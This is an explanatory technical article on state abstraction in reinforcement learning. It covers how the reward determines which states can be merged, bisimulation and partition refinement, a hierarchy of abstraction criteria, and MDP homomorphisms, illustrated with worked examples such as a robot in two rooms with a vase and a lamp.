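# Reward- and Task-Relative State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning

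## States, rewards and the idea of merging states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can by acting and observing the results. The agent may be a game-playing program, a robot or, in some models of cognition, an animal or a person. Almost any environment of interest has more possible situations than an agent could visit, so a practical agent has to treat many of them as the same, which researchers call state abstraction. Which situations an agent can safely merge depends on what earns it reward. For example, the colour of the houses along a street doesn't matter to a taxi driver, but it does to a painter looking for houses that need a new coat.

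### Markov decision processes

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment, and an action is a choice available to the agent. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward with expected value R(s, a). The Markov assumption is that, given the current state and action, earlier history does not affect what happens next. When history does matter, including the last few steps in the state can usually restore the assumption.

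The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps from now counts about 35 per cent as much as the same immediate reward.

Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, separates the items in this list that describe the agent's objectives, the reward function and the discount factor, from the transition probabilities, which describe how the environment works. Removing the reward function and discount factor leaves a controlled Markov process. Two agents can act in the same controlled Markov process and still face different MDPs because they are rewarded for different things.

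A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards for an agent that starts there and follows the policy. An optimal policy has the highest achievable value in every state. That highest value, V∗, satisfies the Bellman equation, which Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write in two parts:

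V∗(s) = the largest Q∗(s, a) over all actions a

Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′. Q∗(s, a), the action value, is what the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that the agent can go left or right. Going left pays 1 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. Going right pays nothing and leads for certain to a state worth 6. Then:

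Q∗(s, left) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 5.5

Q∗(s, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

The state has a value of 5.5, and the optimal policy goes left. If the reward for going left were only 0.5, the value of that action would fall to 5.0 and the optimal policy would go right, even though the environment's transitions would be the same.

The equation also gives a method of planning. A planner starts with a guess at every state's value, computes the right-hand side from those guesses and stores the result as a better guess. This step is called a Bellman update. Value iteration, the standard algorithm for planning in an MDP, repeats the update over all states until the values stop changing.

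### Partitions of the states

A state abstraction is a function that maps states to a smaller set of abstract states. It partitions the states into blocks, with each state in exactly one block. An agent that chooses actions based only on the abstract state follows the same rule in every state of a block.

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) illustrates the idea with a wide hallway whose exit is at the far end. The agent moves one cell at a time, forward, back, left or right. If the hallway is 5 cells wide and 20 cells long, there are 100 states. Moving sideways doesn't bring the agent closer to the exit, so all five cells in a row have the same value and the same best action. The agent can therefore merge each row into one abstract state and track only how far along the hallway it is, which reduces the 100 states to 20. To act, it looks up the abstract state that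 contains its cell and takes the action its policy gives for that abstract state.

If the agent instead merges only one row of the hallway and keeps the other cells separate, a step forward out of the merged row lands in one of five cells, depending on a column that the block does not record. One can still build an abstract MDP by taking a weighted average over the cells in the block. Its predictions about the column will often be wrong, but its best policy may still reach the exit just as fast. Abel calls such models wrong and potentially useful.

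One partition is finer than another if it keeps every distinction that the other keeps and more; the other is then coarser. The finest partition gives each state its own block, and the coarsest puts all states into one. Many pairs of partitions can't be ordered this way. For example, a second agent in the same hallway that earns its reward by touching the left-hand wall can ignore the rows and merge each column into one block, leaving 5 blocks. Neither this partition nor the 20-block one is finer than the other. An agent that had to be ready for either reward would need to know both row and column, so it would need all 100 states.

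### Why an agent merges at all

Merging states saves memory and computing time. With four actions, a table of action values has 400 entries for the full hallway and 80 for the merged rows. Value iteration also runs faster, because it visits every state on every pass. In larger problems these savings determine whether planning is possible, because the number of states multiplies with each new variable in the description. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) presents abstraction as a way to moderate this combinatorial explosion, and points out that exact merging does not help in environments where no two situations are exactly alike.

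Merging states can also help when data is limited. Suppose the agent has recorded 4,000 steps, spread evenly over cells and actions, which gives it 10 samples for each cell and action. Merging the cells in each row raises this to 50 samples for each row and action. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so merging more than halves it. Jiang and colleagues bound the loss from acting on a learned abstract model, and their bound has two parts. The estimation error falls as data accumulates and is smaller for coarse partitions. The approximation error comes from merging states that differ, and more data does not reduce it. With little data, an agent can therefore do better with a coarse partition that ignores some real differences than with a finer, more accurate one. As data grows, the balance shifts towards finer partitions, so two agents with the same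 reward but different amounts of experience may do best with different partitions. Because the bound is only an upper limit on the loss, it shows the direction of this shift but not exactly when to switch.

### What a merger may have to preserve

Merging states "safely" can mean at least three things. The strictest standard is to preserve the dynamics. Two states may share a block only if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to each block with the same probability, an equivalence called bisimulation. A looser standard is to preserve the values, so that every action has the same Q∗ in both states. The loosest requires only that the same action be best in both. A partition that preserves the dynamics also preserves the values, and one that preserves the values also preserves the best action, so each looser standard permits coarser partitions. All three standards depend on the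 reward, the first directly and the other two through the sum of future rewards.

Planning requires more than the best action in each state, because planning at one state uses the values of others. Suppose an agent at a fork can turn left into corridor A for a reward of −1, or right into corridor B for a reward of 0. In both corridors the best action is to walk forward, which ends the task with a reward of 10 in A and 1 in B. A partition that preserves only best actions may therefore merge A and B. If the two are weighted equally, the merged corridor has a value of 5.5 whichever way the agent turns. With γ = 0.9, turning right then looks better (4.95 against 3.95), so the agent receives a final reward of 1 instead of 10. The agent could still follow the optimal policy under this partition by turning left and then walking forward, but planning in the merged model does not find that policy.

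*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, gives an example in which the three-way difference determines which variables an agent must keep. The paper's finer classification adds two intermediate standards. One preserves action values under every policy, and the other preserves the best action together with its value. In the paper's small grid world, a state consists of a position (X and Y), a Color and a Counter, and Color and Counter each have d possible settings. Two of the four actions only raise one of these settings and incur a penalty, which for Color grows with Color itself. The agent needs X, Y and Color to preserve the optimal action values, but only X and Y to preserve the best action and its value. The X-Y partition is the smallest of those considered here that still guarantees optimal planning. X is enough to preserve the best action alone, but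 standard planning with only X produces a policy that is suboptimal in the real grid. With d = 10, each position has 100 combinations of Color and Counter. Keeping X, Y and Color reduces these to 10, while the two coarser partitions ignore both variables.

### Learning with and without a world model

What an abstraction has to preserve also depends on how the agent learns. A model-based agent estimates transition probabilities and rewards, which gives it a world model that predicts what follows from an action, and then plans with that model. R-Max, an early model-based algorithm, starts by assuming that every untried action gives the maximum reward, which leads the agent to explore. It replaces these assumptions with observed averages once it has enough data. A model-free agent does not predict next states. Q-learning, the best-known example, keeps a table of action values. After each step,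 it moves the value of the action taken slightly towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Some model-free methods also do without values and adjust the policy directly.

If the reward changes, a model-based agent can keep its estimates of the transition probabilities and plan again, whereas a table of action values is tied to the old reward. But Abel reviews results in which small errors in a model's one-step predictions grow exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The line between model-based and model-free methods is also blurry. For example, the game-playing program MuZero plans with a model that predicts rewards, values and a policy, without having to reproduce what the game looks like.

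The problem shown by the fork also affects model-free learning. Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning reaches an optimal policy on partitions that preserve the dynamics or the optimal action values. On a partition that preserves the best action and its value, Q-learning may never converge unless the agent's behaviour stays fixed during learning, though the resulting values still identify the right actions. On a partition that preserves only the best action, it can converge to a suboptimal policy. They add that methods that search directly for a policy may still succeed there.

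### Latent states in neural networks

Modern agents usually receive camera images or other raw observations, and rarely a list of states or a partition of them. A neural network called an encoder turns each observation, or a short run of them, into a vector called the latent state, from which the network computes its actions or value estimates. According to Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a good encoder places observations that call for similar treatment close together, even when they look quite different, so that nearby vectors have similar values. The result is a soft version of a partition. If two street scenes that differ only in the colour of the buildings land close enough together, the later layers will treat them almost alike. Konidaris argues that deep networks probably owe part of their success to this.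 Because the policy depends only on the final layer, training pushes the earlier layers towards a processed form of the input that suits the task. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, treat plain aggregation of states and deep learned representations as members of one family. However, a true partition deletes the distinctions between the states it merges, while another network may still be able to recover a distinction that a latent state has shrunk almost to nothing.

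### Agents with different rewards

Konidaris imagines a robot in front of three chessboards that differ in colour, size and viewing angle but hold the same position. To play, the robot has to treat them as one state. An appraiser of antique chess sets could ignore the position but would need nearly everything that the player discards, even though both receive the same visual input. If the right partition depends on the reward, it is unclear what agents with different rewards share.

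In the hallway, the exit-seeker and the wall-seeker share no distinctions, since the only partition coarser than both the exit-seeker's rows and the wall-seeker's columns puts the whole hallway into a single block. But the hallway is a special case because its two coordinates never interact, and most agents face more than one task. To carry an abstraction over from solved tasks to new ones, Walsh and colleagues kept every variable that mattered in any of the solved tasks. Under that rule, additional tasks can make the partition finer but never coarser, so agents with long and different histories might come to keep many of the same distinctions. Walsh and colleagues caution that the retained variables may not be enough if there are few solved tasks or the new task is unusual.

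Proofs can establish which states are safe to merge for a given reward or set of rewards, and what success at many tasks requires of an agent. They don't show what information a network trained on finite data will keep, so researchers have to study that by running training experiments and inspecting the trained agents. Experiments on people can test whether human planners also leave out details that are irrelevant to their current goal. None of these methods alone can establish whether capable learners end up with the same concepts whatever their goals, so the case for or against that claim has to draw on all of them.

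## Proofs about exact merging and how the result depends on the reward

For bisimulation, the strictest standard for merging states, later work on MDPs commonly cites the definition by Givan, Dean and Greig (2003). An equivalence relation on the states is a bisimulation if, for any two equivalent states s and s′ and for every action a:

R(s, a) = R(s′, a)

Σ P(u | s, a) = Σ P(u | s′, a) for every equivalence class C, where both sums run over the states u in C

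Because the second condition is about classes of next states, two equivalent states may lead to different next states, as long as those next states are equivalent. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the idea to older work on lumpable Markov chains, whose states can be grouped so that the sequence of groups is also a Markov chain.

Every MDP has at least one bisimulation, because a partition that puts each state in its own block trivially meets both conditions. The useful bisimulation is the coarsest one, which merges as many states as the definition allows.

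### Why a bisimulation is safe

Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that solving the merged MDP exactly gives an exact solution of the original. To see why, suppose value iteration starts with a value of zero for every state, so that all states in a block have equal values. Two states in the same block have the same reward for each action and the same probability of reaching each block, so the first Bellman update also gives them equal values. The same argument applies to every later update, and therefore to the optimal values to which the updates converge.

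*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also states a converse, that a partition is a bisimulation exactly when the Bellman update of every function that is constant within blocks is also constant within blocks. A partition that only preserves the optimal values needs the optimal value function to be constant within blocks, but the Bellman updates of other such functions don't have to be.

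### Finding the coarsest bisimulation

The definition looks circular, since whether two states are equivalent depends on which other states are. The standard algorithm, partition refinement, gets around this by starting with too few distinctions and adding only those it is forced to add. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, describe the version by Givan, Dean and Greig, which runs as follows:

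1. Put two states in the same block if they have the same reward for every action.
2. Pick two blocks, B and C (which may be the same block), and an action. For each state in C, add up the probabilities that the action leads into B.
3. If these totals differ, split C into smaller blocks within which they agree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no choice of blocks and action leads to a split.

The algorithm must stop, because each split adds a block and there can't be more blocks than states. It also never separates bisimilar states. Before each split, every block is a union of classes of the coarsest bisimulation. If two states differ in their probability of reaching a block B, they also differ in their probability of reaching at least one class inside B, so they are not bisimilar. Dean and Givan use this argument to show that the coarsest partition is unique and that the number of splits grows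 only linearly with the number of blocks in it.

### A robot, a vase and a lamp

Take a robot that moves between two rooms, A and B, in a house with a vase and a lamp. Its state consists of the room it is in, whether the vase is intact or broken, and whether the lamp is on or off, which makes 8 states. It has three actions:

- "Walk" takes the robot to the other room for certain and breaks the vase.
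- "Detour" takes it to the other room with probability 0.8, otherwise leaves it where it is, and spares the vase.
- "Wait" changes neither the room nor the vase.

A broken vase stays broken. The lamp is on at the next step with probability 0.5, whatever the robot does. The robot's reward depends only on the current state.

Reward 1 gives 1 for being in room B. Step 1 of the algorithm produces two blocks, one for each room. From every state in room A, walking leads to the B block with probability 1, the detour with probability 0.8 and waiting with probability 0. For each action, the four states in room B also have the same probability of moving to each block. The algorithm therefore splits neither block, and the coarsest bisimulation has 2 classes, which don't depend on the vase or the lamp.

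Reward 2 also pays 1 for being in room B, but subtracts 1 while the vase is broken. Step 1 now produces three blocks:

- room B with an intact vase (reward 1)
- room A with a broken vase (reward −1)
- room A with an intact vase, together with room B with a broken vase (reward 0)

The algorithm splits the zero-reward block because the probability of staying in the block when the robot walks differs between its states. From room A with an intact vase, the probability is 1, because the robot ends up in room B with a broken vase, which is in the same block. From room B with a broken vase, it is 0, because the robot ends up in room A with a broken vase, where the reward is −1. The resulting 4 classes, one for each combination of room and vase condition, need no further splitting.

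Reward 3 equals 1 while the lamp is on. It produces 2 classes, lamp on and lamp off, because every action leads to each of them with probability 0.5. These classes cut across those of reward 1, since each room contains two states with the lamp on and two with it off. If the reward is the same in every state, all 8 states form a single class.

| Reward | Blocks after step 1 | Classes at the end | What the classes distinguish |
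|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 (room B) | 2 | 2 | room |
| Reward 2 (room B, minus broken vase) | 3 | 4 | room and vase |
| Reward 3 (lamp on) | 2 | 2 | lamp |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | nothing |
| Rewards 1, 2 and 3 together | 8 | 8 | room, vase and lamp |

The last row is for a robot that must be ready for any of the three rewards. Reward 2 requires the room and the vase, and reward 3 requires the lamp, so the robot can't merge any states.

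### What the reward does and does not determine

The algorithm uses the reward only in step 1, to check which states earn equal amounts. Every later split comes from the dynamics. Reversing the sign of the reward therefore leaves the partition unchanged, so agents with opposite goals can have the same coarsest bisimulation. For example, a robot that loses 1 for being in room B has the same two classes as one that gains 1 there, although the first avoids the room and the second heads for it. The discount factor doesn't affect the partition either, because it isn't in the definition.

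A variable can also matter under a reward that doesn't depend on it directly. The robot can ignore the vase under reward 1 only because a broken vase doesn't affect how the robot moves. Suppose that shards on the floor reduced the detour's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.5. The states in room A would then differ in their probability of reaching room B, and refinement would split them by the condition of the vase. There would be 4 classes under reward 1, even though that reward gives nothing for an intact vase.

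For any two states, some reward has different values in them. So an agent that must handle every possible reward can't merge any states exactly, in any environment. Exact merging can be possible if the rewards are restricted to a smaller family. In the original version of the robot's house, the 4 classes of reward 2 work for every reward that depends only on the room and the vase.

Exact equality is a strict requirement. If the detour succeeded with probability 0.8001 when the lamp was on and 0.8 when it was off, the lamp would count as relevant under reward 1. Bisimulation metrics relax the definition by measuring how far two states are from being bisimilar.

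### Five criteria from fine to coarse

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) defined five criteria for merging states in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, and Walsh and colleagues summarise what each one guarantees. The table lists the criteria from finest to coarsest. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) points out that the finest, φmodel, is the same as bisimulation.

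| Criterion | What merged states must share | Planning in the merged MDP | Q-learning on the merged states |
|---|---|---|---|
| φmodel | rewards and probabilities of reaching each block | optimal | converges to an optimal policy |
| φQπ | action values under every policy | optimal | converges to an optimal policy |
| φQ∗ | optimal action values | optimal | converges to an optimal policy |
| φa∗ | a best action and its value | optimal | may not converge unless behaviour is fixed, but its values still identify best actions |
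| φπ∗ | a best action | can be suboptimal | can converge to a suboptimal policy |

The guarantees for Q-learning hold only in the long run. As Abel explains, they assume, among other things, that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An agent that always takes the action that currently looks best may stop trying some actions, so Q-learning agents usually take a random action some of the time.

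Each step down the table discards specific information. Suppose that one state always leads to an ending that pays 5, while another leads with equal probability to an ending that pays 10 or one that pays nothing. The expected reward is the same under any policy, so φQπ allows an agent to merge the two states, whereas φmodel keeps them apart because they lead to different classes. φQπ is the coarser criterion only if "every policy" means every policy that follows the same rule throughout a block. Otherwise, under reward 1, a robot could follow a policy that leaves room A only if the vase is intact, and states that bisimulation merges would have different values under that policy.

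Under φQ∗, merged states no longer need to have the same values under policies that the agent has no reason to follow. For example, two doors might each lead to a room with two drawers. The better drawer holds 5 coins in both rooms, but the worse one is empty in one room and holds 3 coins in the other. The doors have the same optimal value but different values under a policy that opens the worse drawer. The next criterion, φa∗, also drops the requirement that the values of inferior actions match. In the version of the house with shards on the floor, a robot with reward 1 never needs the detour, because walking always succeeds. The vase affects only the value of the detour, so φQ∗ retains information about the vase and φa∗ does not.

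*Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) ties the abstraction to a single policy instead. It merges state-action pairs if the distribution of their total future reward under that policy is the same after sorting into a fixed number of bins. The paper proves that the coarsest bisimulation meets this condition for any policy that treats bisimilar states alike. The condition usually allows much more merging, so such an abstraction should be easier to learn than a bisimulation. However, its guarantee is narrower, because different distinctions can matter under a different policy.

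### Where the coarsest criterion fails

In the robot's original house, φπ∗ is the only one of the five criteria that allows fewer classes than bisimulation. Under reward 3, no action affects the lamp, so every action is optimal in every state and φπ∗ can merge all 8 states. The other criteria separate states by whether the lamp is on, because the reward, and therefore the value, is higher when it is.

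Under reward 2, the best action in room A is to take the detour if the vase is intact and to walk if it is already broken. In room B, the best action is always to wait. The φπ∗ criterion therefore allows three blocks, one of which covers all of room B. These blocks are enough to describe the optimal policy but not to find it, as with the two merged corridors at the fork. A planner that weights the states in room B equally assigns the merged block a reward of 0.5 per step. Walking is certain to reach this block, while the detour reaches it with probability 0.8, so the planner chooses to walk. The robot breaks the vase and then receives 0 per step in room B, where the detour would eventually have given it 1 per step.

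The sign of the reward also matters under this criterion. A robot with the negative of reward 2 does best in room A with a broken vase, so it waits there and walks in every other state. It needs two blocks, while a robot with reward 2 needs three, even though bisimulation gives both robots the same four classes. So whether agents with opposed goals share an abstraction depends on the criterion used.

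Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, studied a version of the φπ∗ criterion for whole variables. They call a variable policy-irrelevant if some optimal policy takes the same action whatever the variable's value. In one of their test cases, a simulated taxi on a 5-by-5 grid picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and delivers them to one of the four. The taxi's position, the passenger's location and the destination together give 500 states. They ran Q-learning 25 times, for about 75,000 steps each, and applied statistical tests to the learned values. According to the tests, the destination was irrelevant everywhere on the grid when the passenger was waiting at one corner. Once the passenger was in the taxi, it was relevant everywhere except in four squares, where driving north was a best action for every destination. A bisimulation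 would have to keep the destination even while the passenger was waiting, because it affects the length of the later journey and therefore future rewards.

To avoid the planning failure, Jong and Stone apply a merger only inside an option, an action that can last for many steps. The agent ignores the irrelevant variables while the option runs, but it still sees the full state when it decides whether to start the option. If the merger is unsafe in some state, the option earns less reward than the alternatives, and the agent can learn not to use it there.

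A different learning algorithm can also make a coarse partition usable. *Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) considers a corridor in which the agent should always go right but can't tell the inner positions apart. These positions have different values, so no single value is correct for the merged block, and ordinary Q-learning made no progress in the paper's experiments even when the corridor was very short. A variant called Committed Q-learning quickly found the optimal policy in the same experiments. It picks an action when the agent enters a block and repeats it until the agent leaves. The block then effectively takes on the value of the state through which the agent enters, and that value is enough to show that going right is best.

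Eberhard and colleagues proved that Committed Q-learning finds the best policy available to an agent without memory whenever the environment is "rewire-robust". Roughly, this means that changing which of a block's existing entrances the agent comes in by would not change which policy is best. The condition is strictly weaker than requiring equal optimal action values within blocks, so which states can be safely merged depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the reward. Their setting still requires all states in a block to have the same reward, which rules out merging all of room B under reward 2.

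### How hard it is to find the smallest abstraction

If the input lists every state, partition refinement finds the coarsest bisimulation in time polynomial in the number of states. Large problems have too many states for this to be practical. Adding 20 lamps to the robot's house would raise the number of states from 8 to about 8.4 million, even though reward 1 would still give only two classes.

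Planners therefore often work with factored descriptions, which specify how each variable changes without listing the states. Dean and Givan showed that finding the coarsest bisimulation from such a description is NP-hard when logical formulas describe the blocks, so most computer scientists doubt that any algorithm can always do it in polynomial time. The problem remains NP-hard even if the final partition has a short description, partly because it is hard to keep the formulas simple along the way. In *Model Minimization, Regression, and Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Givan and Dean (1997) found a similar obstacle in classical planning, where actions have deterministic outcomes and the agent tries to reach a goal.

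A planner can avoid this computation by accepting a finer partition than necessary. Dean and Givan proved that refinement still leads to an optimal policy if each split separates at least the states it must separate. One fast method keeps or drops whole variables. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 only for being in room B with an intact vase. Once the vase is broken, the robot can never receive a reward again, so the room stops mattering and the coarsest bisimulation has 3 classes. The whole-variable method has to keep both the room and the vase, which gives 4 classes. The extra class takes up some memory but does not reduce the reward.

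Allowing small differences within a block makes the search for the smallest partition harder still. Even-Dar and Mansour proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a partition of a given size exists in which merged states differ by at most a fixed tolerance, even if the input lists every state. Unlike exact equivalence, similarity isn't transitive, so a state can be close enough to merge with either of two others that are too far apart to merge with each other. It can then be grouped with at most one of them, and that choice affects how other states can be grouped. The proof works even when every action leads to all states with equal probability, so differences in reward are enough to make the problem hard. For n states, their approximation algorithm may return a model up to 2√n times larger than the smallest one, or a model whose error is up to √n times the tolerance.

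### Permitted and actual merging

These theorems show which distinctions an agent can drop without losing reward, but not which ones it will drop. Under reward 1, a robot that tracks only the room walks to room B and waits there. A robot that tracks all 8 states can follow the same policy and earn the same reward. Both break the vase if they start in room A, and an observer could not tell from their behaviour which one tracks the vase. The theorems also do not rule out a learner that merges too many states. For example, a robot with reward 2 could ignore the vase and earn less than it would by tracking it.

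Even methods designed for merging states often keep more of them separate than they need to. Walsh and colleagues note that several well-known techniques don't produce the coarsest partition their own criterion allows. The methods Dean and Givan analysed also produce finer partitions than necessary, to run faster.

Learning from limited experience can also preserve irrelevant distinctions. Jong and Stone give an example with two binary variables, X and Y, in which an optimal policy can ignore Y. In one of the four states, both actions end the task with a reward of 3. After 50 episodes of Q-learning, the agent had found an optimal policy, but its value estimates for these two actions were 3.00 and 2.60. The learned values therefore made Y appear necessary.

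## Proofs about merging symmetric states and actions

Bisimulation compares the effects of the same action in two states, which rules out some mergers that seem natural. For example, balancing a pole that tips left on a moving cart is the same problem as balancing one that tips right, except that the cart has to move the other way. Bisimulation keeps these states separate because pushing the cart left helps in one and does harm in the other. An MDP homomorphism can merge them because it can match an action in one state with a different action in the other.

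### The definition

Ravindran and Barto proposed MDP homomorphisms in 2001, adapting an idea from the theory of finite automata. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, develops the theory in full. A homomorphism connects a large MDP to a smaller one. A function f sends each state s to a state f(s) of the small MDP, and for each state s a further function gₛ sends the actions available in s to the actions available in f(s). Every state and action of the small MDP must have at least one counterpart in the large one. For all states s and t and every action a:

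R′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a)

P′(f(t) | f(s), gₛ(a)) = Σ P(u | s, a), where the sum runs over all states u with f(u) = f(t)

Here R′ and P′ are the rewards and transition probabilities of the small MDP. If gₛ leaves every action unchanged, these are the conditions for a bisimulation.

The function gₛ can also send two actions in the same state to a single action. In one of Ravindran's examples, a robot delivers coffee to an office and can pick up an umbrella. Its reward depends only on delivering the coffee, and the umbrella doesn't affect how it moves. A homomorphism can therefore drop the umbrella from the state and treat "get umbrella" as the same action as "do nothing". If the robot also earned reward for having the umbrella, the two actions would differ. So the reward affects which actions can be merged, as well as which states.

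### A corridor with two ends

Consider a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. In cells 2, 3 and 4, the agent can step left or right and receives no reward. Cells 1 and 5 are terminal, meaning any action there collects the cell's reward and ends the task.

Suppose that both ends give a reward of 1. Bisimulation merges cells 1 and 5. It can't merge cells 2 and 4, because a step left from cell 2 reaches an end, but a step left from cell 4 reaches the middle. Cell 3 also stays separate, since neither step from it reaches an end. That leaves 4 classes.

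A homomorphism can match "left" in cell 2 with "right" in cell 4 as "outward", and match the two "inward" steps in the same way. Cells 2 and 4 then merge, which leaves 3 classes. Both steps from the middle lead to a cell next to an end, so they count as one action. The two actions in an end cell also count as one, so the corridor's 10 state-action pairs become 4.

Now suppose that only cell 5 gives a reward. Each cell is then a different number of steps from the reward, so no relabelling of actions can merge any of the 5 cells, even though the layout and the agent's movements are the same as before.

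The symmetry depends on the dynamics as well as the reward. If both ends give a reward of 1 but steps to the right fail one time in five, moving outward is less reliable from cell 4 than from cell 2, so the homomorphism cannot merge the two cells.

| Corridor | Classes with fixed action labels | Classes with relabelled actions |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends pay 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Only cell 5 pays | 5 | 5 |
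| Both ends pay 1, steps to the right sometimes fail | 4 | 4 |

The timing of the reward also matters. If the agent received its reward for stepping into cell 5 rather than for acting there, it could earn nothing more in either end cell. The two end cells would then merge, and the middle row of the table would have 4 classes in both columns.

If one agent earns reward only in cell 1 and another only in cell 5, they need to reach opposite ends. Each has to distinguish all five cells. But their MDPs are mirror images, so either agent could use the other's optimal policy after swapping left and right in both the cells and the actions.

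### Lifting a policy back to the large MDP

Ravindran proves that a homomorphism preserves optimal action values:

Q∗(s, a) = Q′∗(f(s), gₛ(a))

The proof follows value iteration, as it does for bisimulation. It also uses the fact that every action in f(s) has a counterpart in s, so the best actions in the two states have the same value.

Equal values alone would not tell the agent what to do in the large MDP. For that, it has to translate the small MDP's policy π′ back through the action maps, which Ravindran calls lifting:

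π(a | s) = π′(gₛ(a) | f(s)) / n

Here n is the number of actions in s that have the same image as a. If π′ is optimal, it chooses only actions with the highest value in f(s). The lifted policy then chooses only actions with the highest value in s, so it is optimal too.

In the corridor with a reward at each end and γ = 0.9, the three abstract states have values of 1 (end), 0.9 (next to an end) and 0.81 (middle). The optimal action next to an end is to move outward, which lifting turns into "left" in cell 2 and "right" in cell 4. In the middle, the formula gives each direction a probability of one half, though any other split would also be optimal.

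The agent can therefore plan without tracking which side of the corridor it is on, but it has to know the side to act. This is an important difference from bisimulation, where an agent can discard the distinctions within a class altogether.

### Finding a homomorphism

Partition refinement can find the smallest homomorphic image if it splits blocks of state-action pairs instead of blocks of states. Ravindran gives a running time that is linear in the number of pairs and quadratic in the number of final blocks. As with bisimulation, the method is impractical for large problems.

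A designer can often spot a symmetry without running the algorithm. Strictly, a symmetry is a one-to-one map of an MDP onto itself that preserves rewards and transitions, such as mirroring the corridor. Swapping two interchangeable objects can also be a symmetry. Ravindran proves that merging all state-action pairs that a group of symmetries maps to one another always gives a homomorphism. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this construction for environments built on a graph, where two states are equivalent if a symmetry of the graph maps one to the other.

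Not every homomorphism comes from a symmetry. Suppose one state leads at random to A, B or C, each of which gives a reward of 1 and leads to the same final state. A homomorphism can merge A, B and C however likely each one is. But swapping two of these states that have different probabilities changes the dynamics, so the swap is not a symmetry.

### Near symmetry

Small differences can rule out an exact homomorphism. If the reward is 1 in cell 1 and 0.9 in cell 5, all five cells are distinct again. But an agent using the lifted policy from the symmetric corridor would lose only about 0.04 of a possible 0.81 if it started in the middle, and nothing if it started elsewhere.

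Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008), in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, measure how close two states are to being equivalent when the agent may match different actions. They first define a distance between state-action pairs:

δ((s, a), (u, b)) = cᵣ |R(s, a) − R(u, b)| + cₚ K(P(· | s, a), P(· | u, b))

The constants cᵣ and cₚ are weights, and K is the Kantorovich distance, which measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution of next states into the other. To compare two states, the method matches each action in either state with the closest action in the other. The distance between the states is the largest distance between matched actions. Since K depends on the distances between next states, the calculation starts with all distances at zero and repeats until they converge. Two states have distance zero exactly when some homomorphism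 merges them.

Taylor and colleagues prove that the difference between two states' optimal values is at most their distance divided by cᵣ. In the corridor whose ends give rewards of 1 and 0.9, with γ = 0.9, cᵣ = 0.1 and cₚ = 0.9, the distance between cells 2 and 4 is 0.009. The bound is therefore 0.09, which is also the true difference in value. If the method could match only actions with the same label, the distance would be about 0.163 and the bound about 1.63, which would be useless because no cell has a value above 1.

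The paper's example is a 25-cell cross, with four arms of six cells each around a central cell. The centre gives a reward of 1, and each move succeeds with probability 0.8. No two cells are bisimilar, but cells at the same distance from the centre are equivalent once actions can be relabelled, which gives 7 classes. Taylor and colleagues grouped cells around randomly chosen ones and varied how much difference they allowed. With relabelling, the number of groups fell quickly and levelled off at around 6 or 7. With fixed labels, neighbouring cells merged first, even though they can behave quite differently.

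### Networks with the symmetry built in

*MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020) applied the theory to neural networks, designing them to respect a symmetry from the start of training. The designer specifies how the symmetry changes the input and how it rearranges the actions. The network must then be equivariant, meaning that transforming its input transforms its output in the corresponding way. If a cart-and-pole image flips from left to right, the probabilities of pushing left and right swap.

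To enforce this, van der Pol and colleagues restrict each layer's weights W to those that satisfy K W = W L for every transformation in the group, where L transforms the layer's input and K its output. They find such weights by averaging K⁻¹ W L over the group. Suppose a single layer takes the agent's position x in the corridor, measured from the middle, and scores "left" as x and "right" as 3x. Mirroring changes the sign of x and swaps the scores, which turns the weights (1, 3) into (−3, −1). Averaging the two gives (−1, 1), so the layer now scores "right" higher on the right-hand side and "left" higher on the left-hand side. The constraint also leaves it with one free parameter instead of two.

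With fewer free parameters, the network can use experience from one state to improve its policy in all equivalent states. Van der Pol and colleagues report that their networks learned faster than unconstrained ones on a cart-and-pole task, a grid world and the video game Pong. These experiments show the benefit of supplying a correct symmetry, but they don't show whether an ordinary network would find it unaided.

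A wrong symmetry can prevent the agent from learning the optimal policy. If only cell 5 gives a reward, a network with the mirror symmetry built in must still choose left and right with equal probability in the middle cell and treat cells 2 and 4 as mirror images. With γ = 0.9, the best policy it can represent has a value of 0.405 from the middle, half the optimal 0.81.

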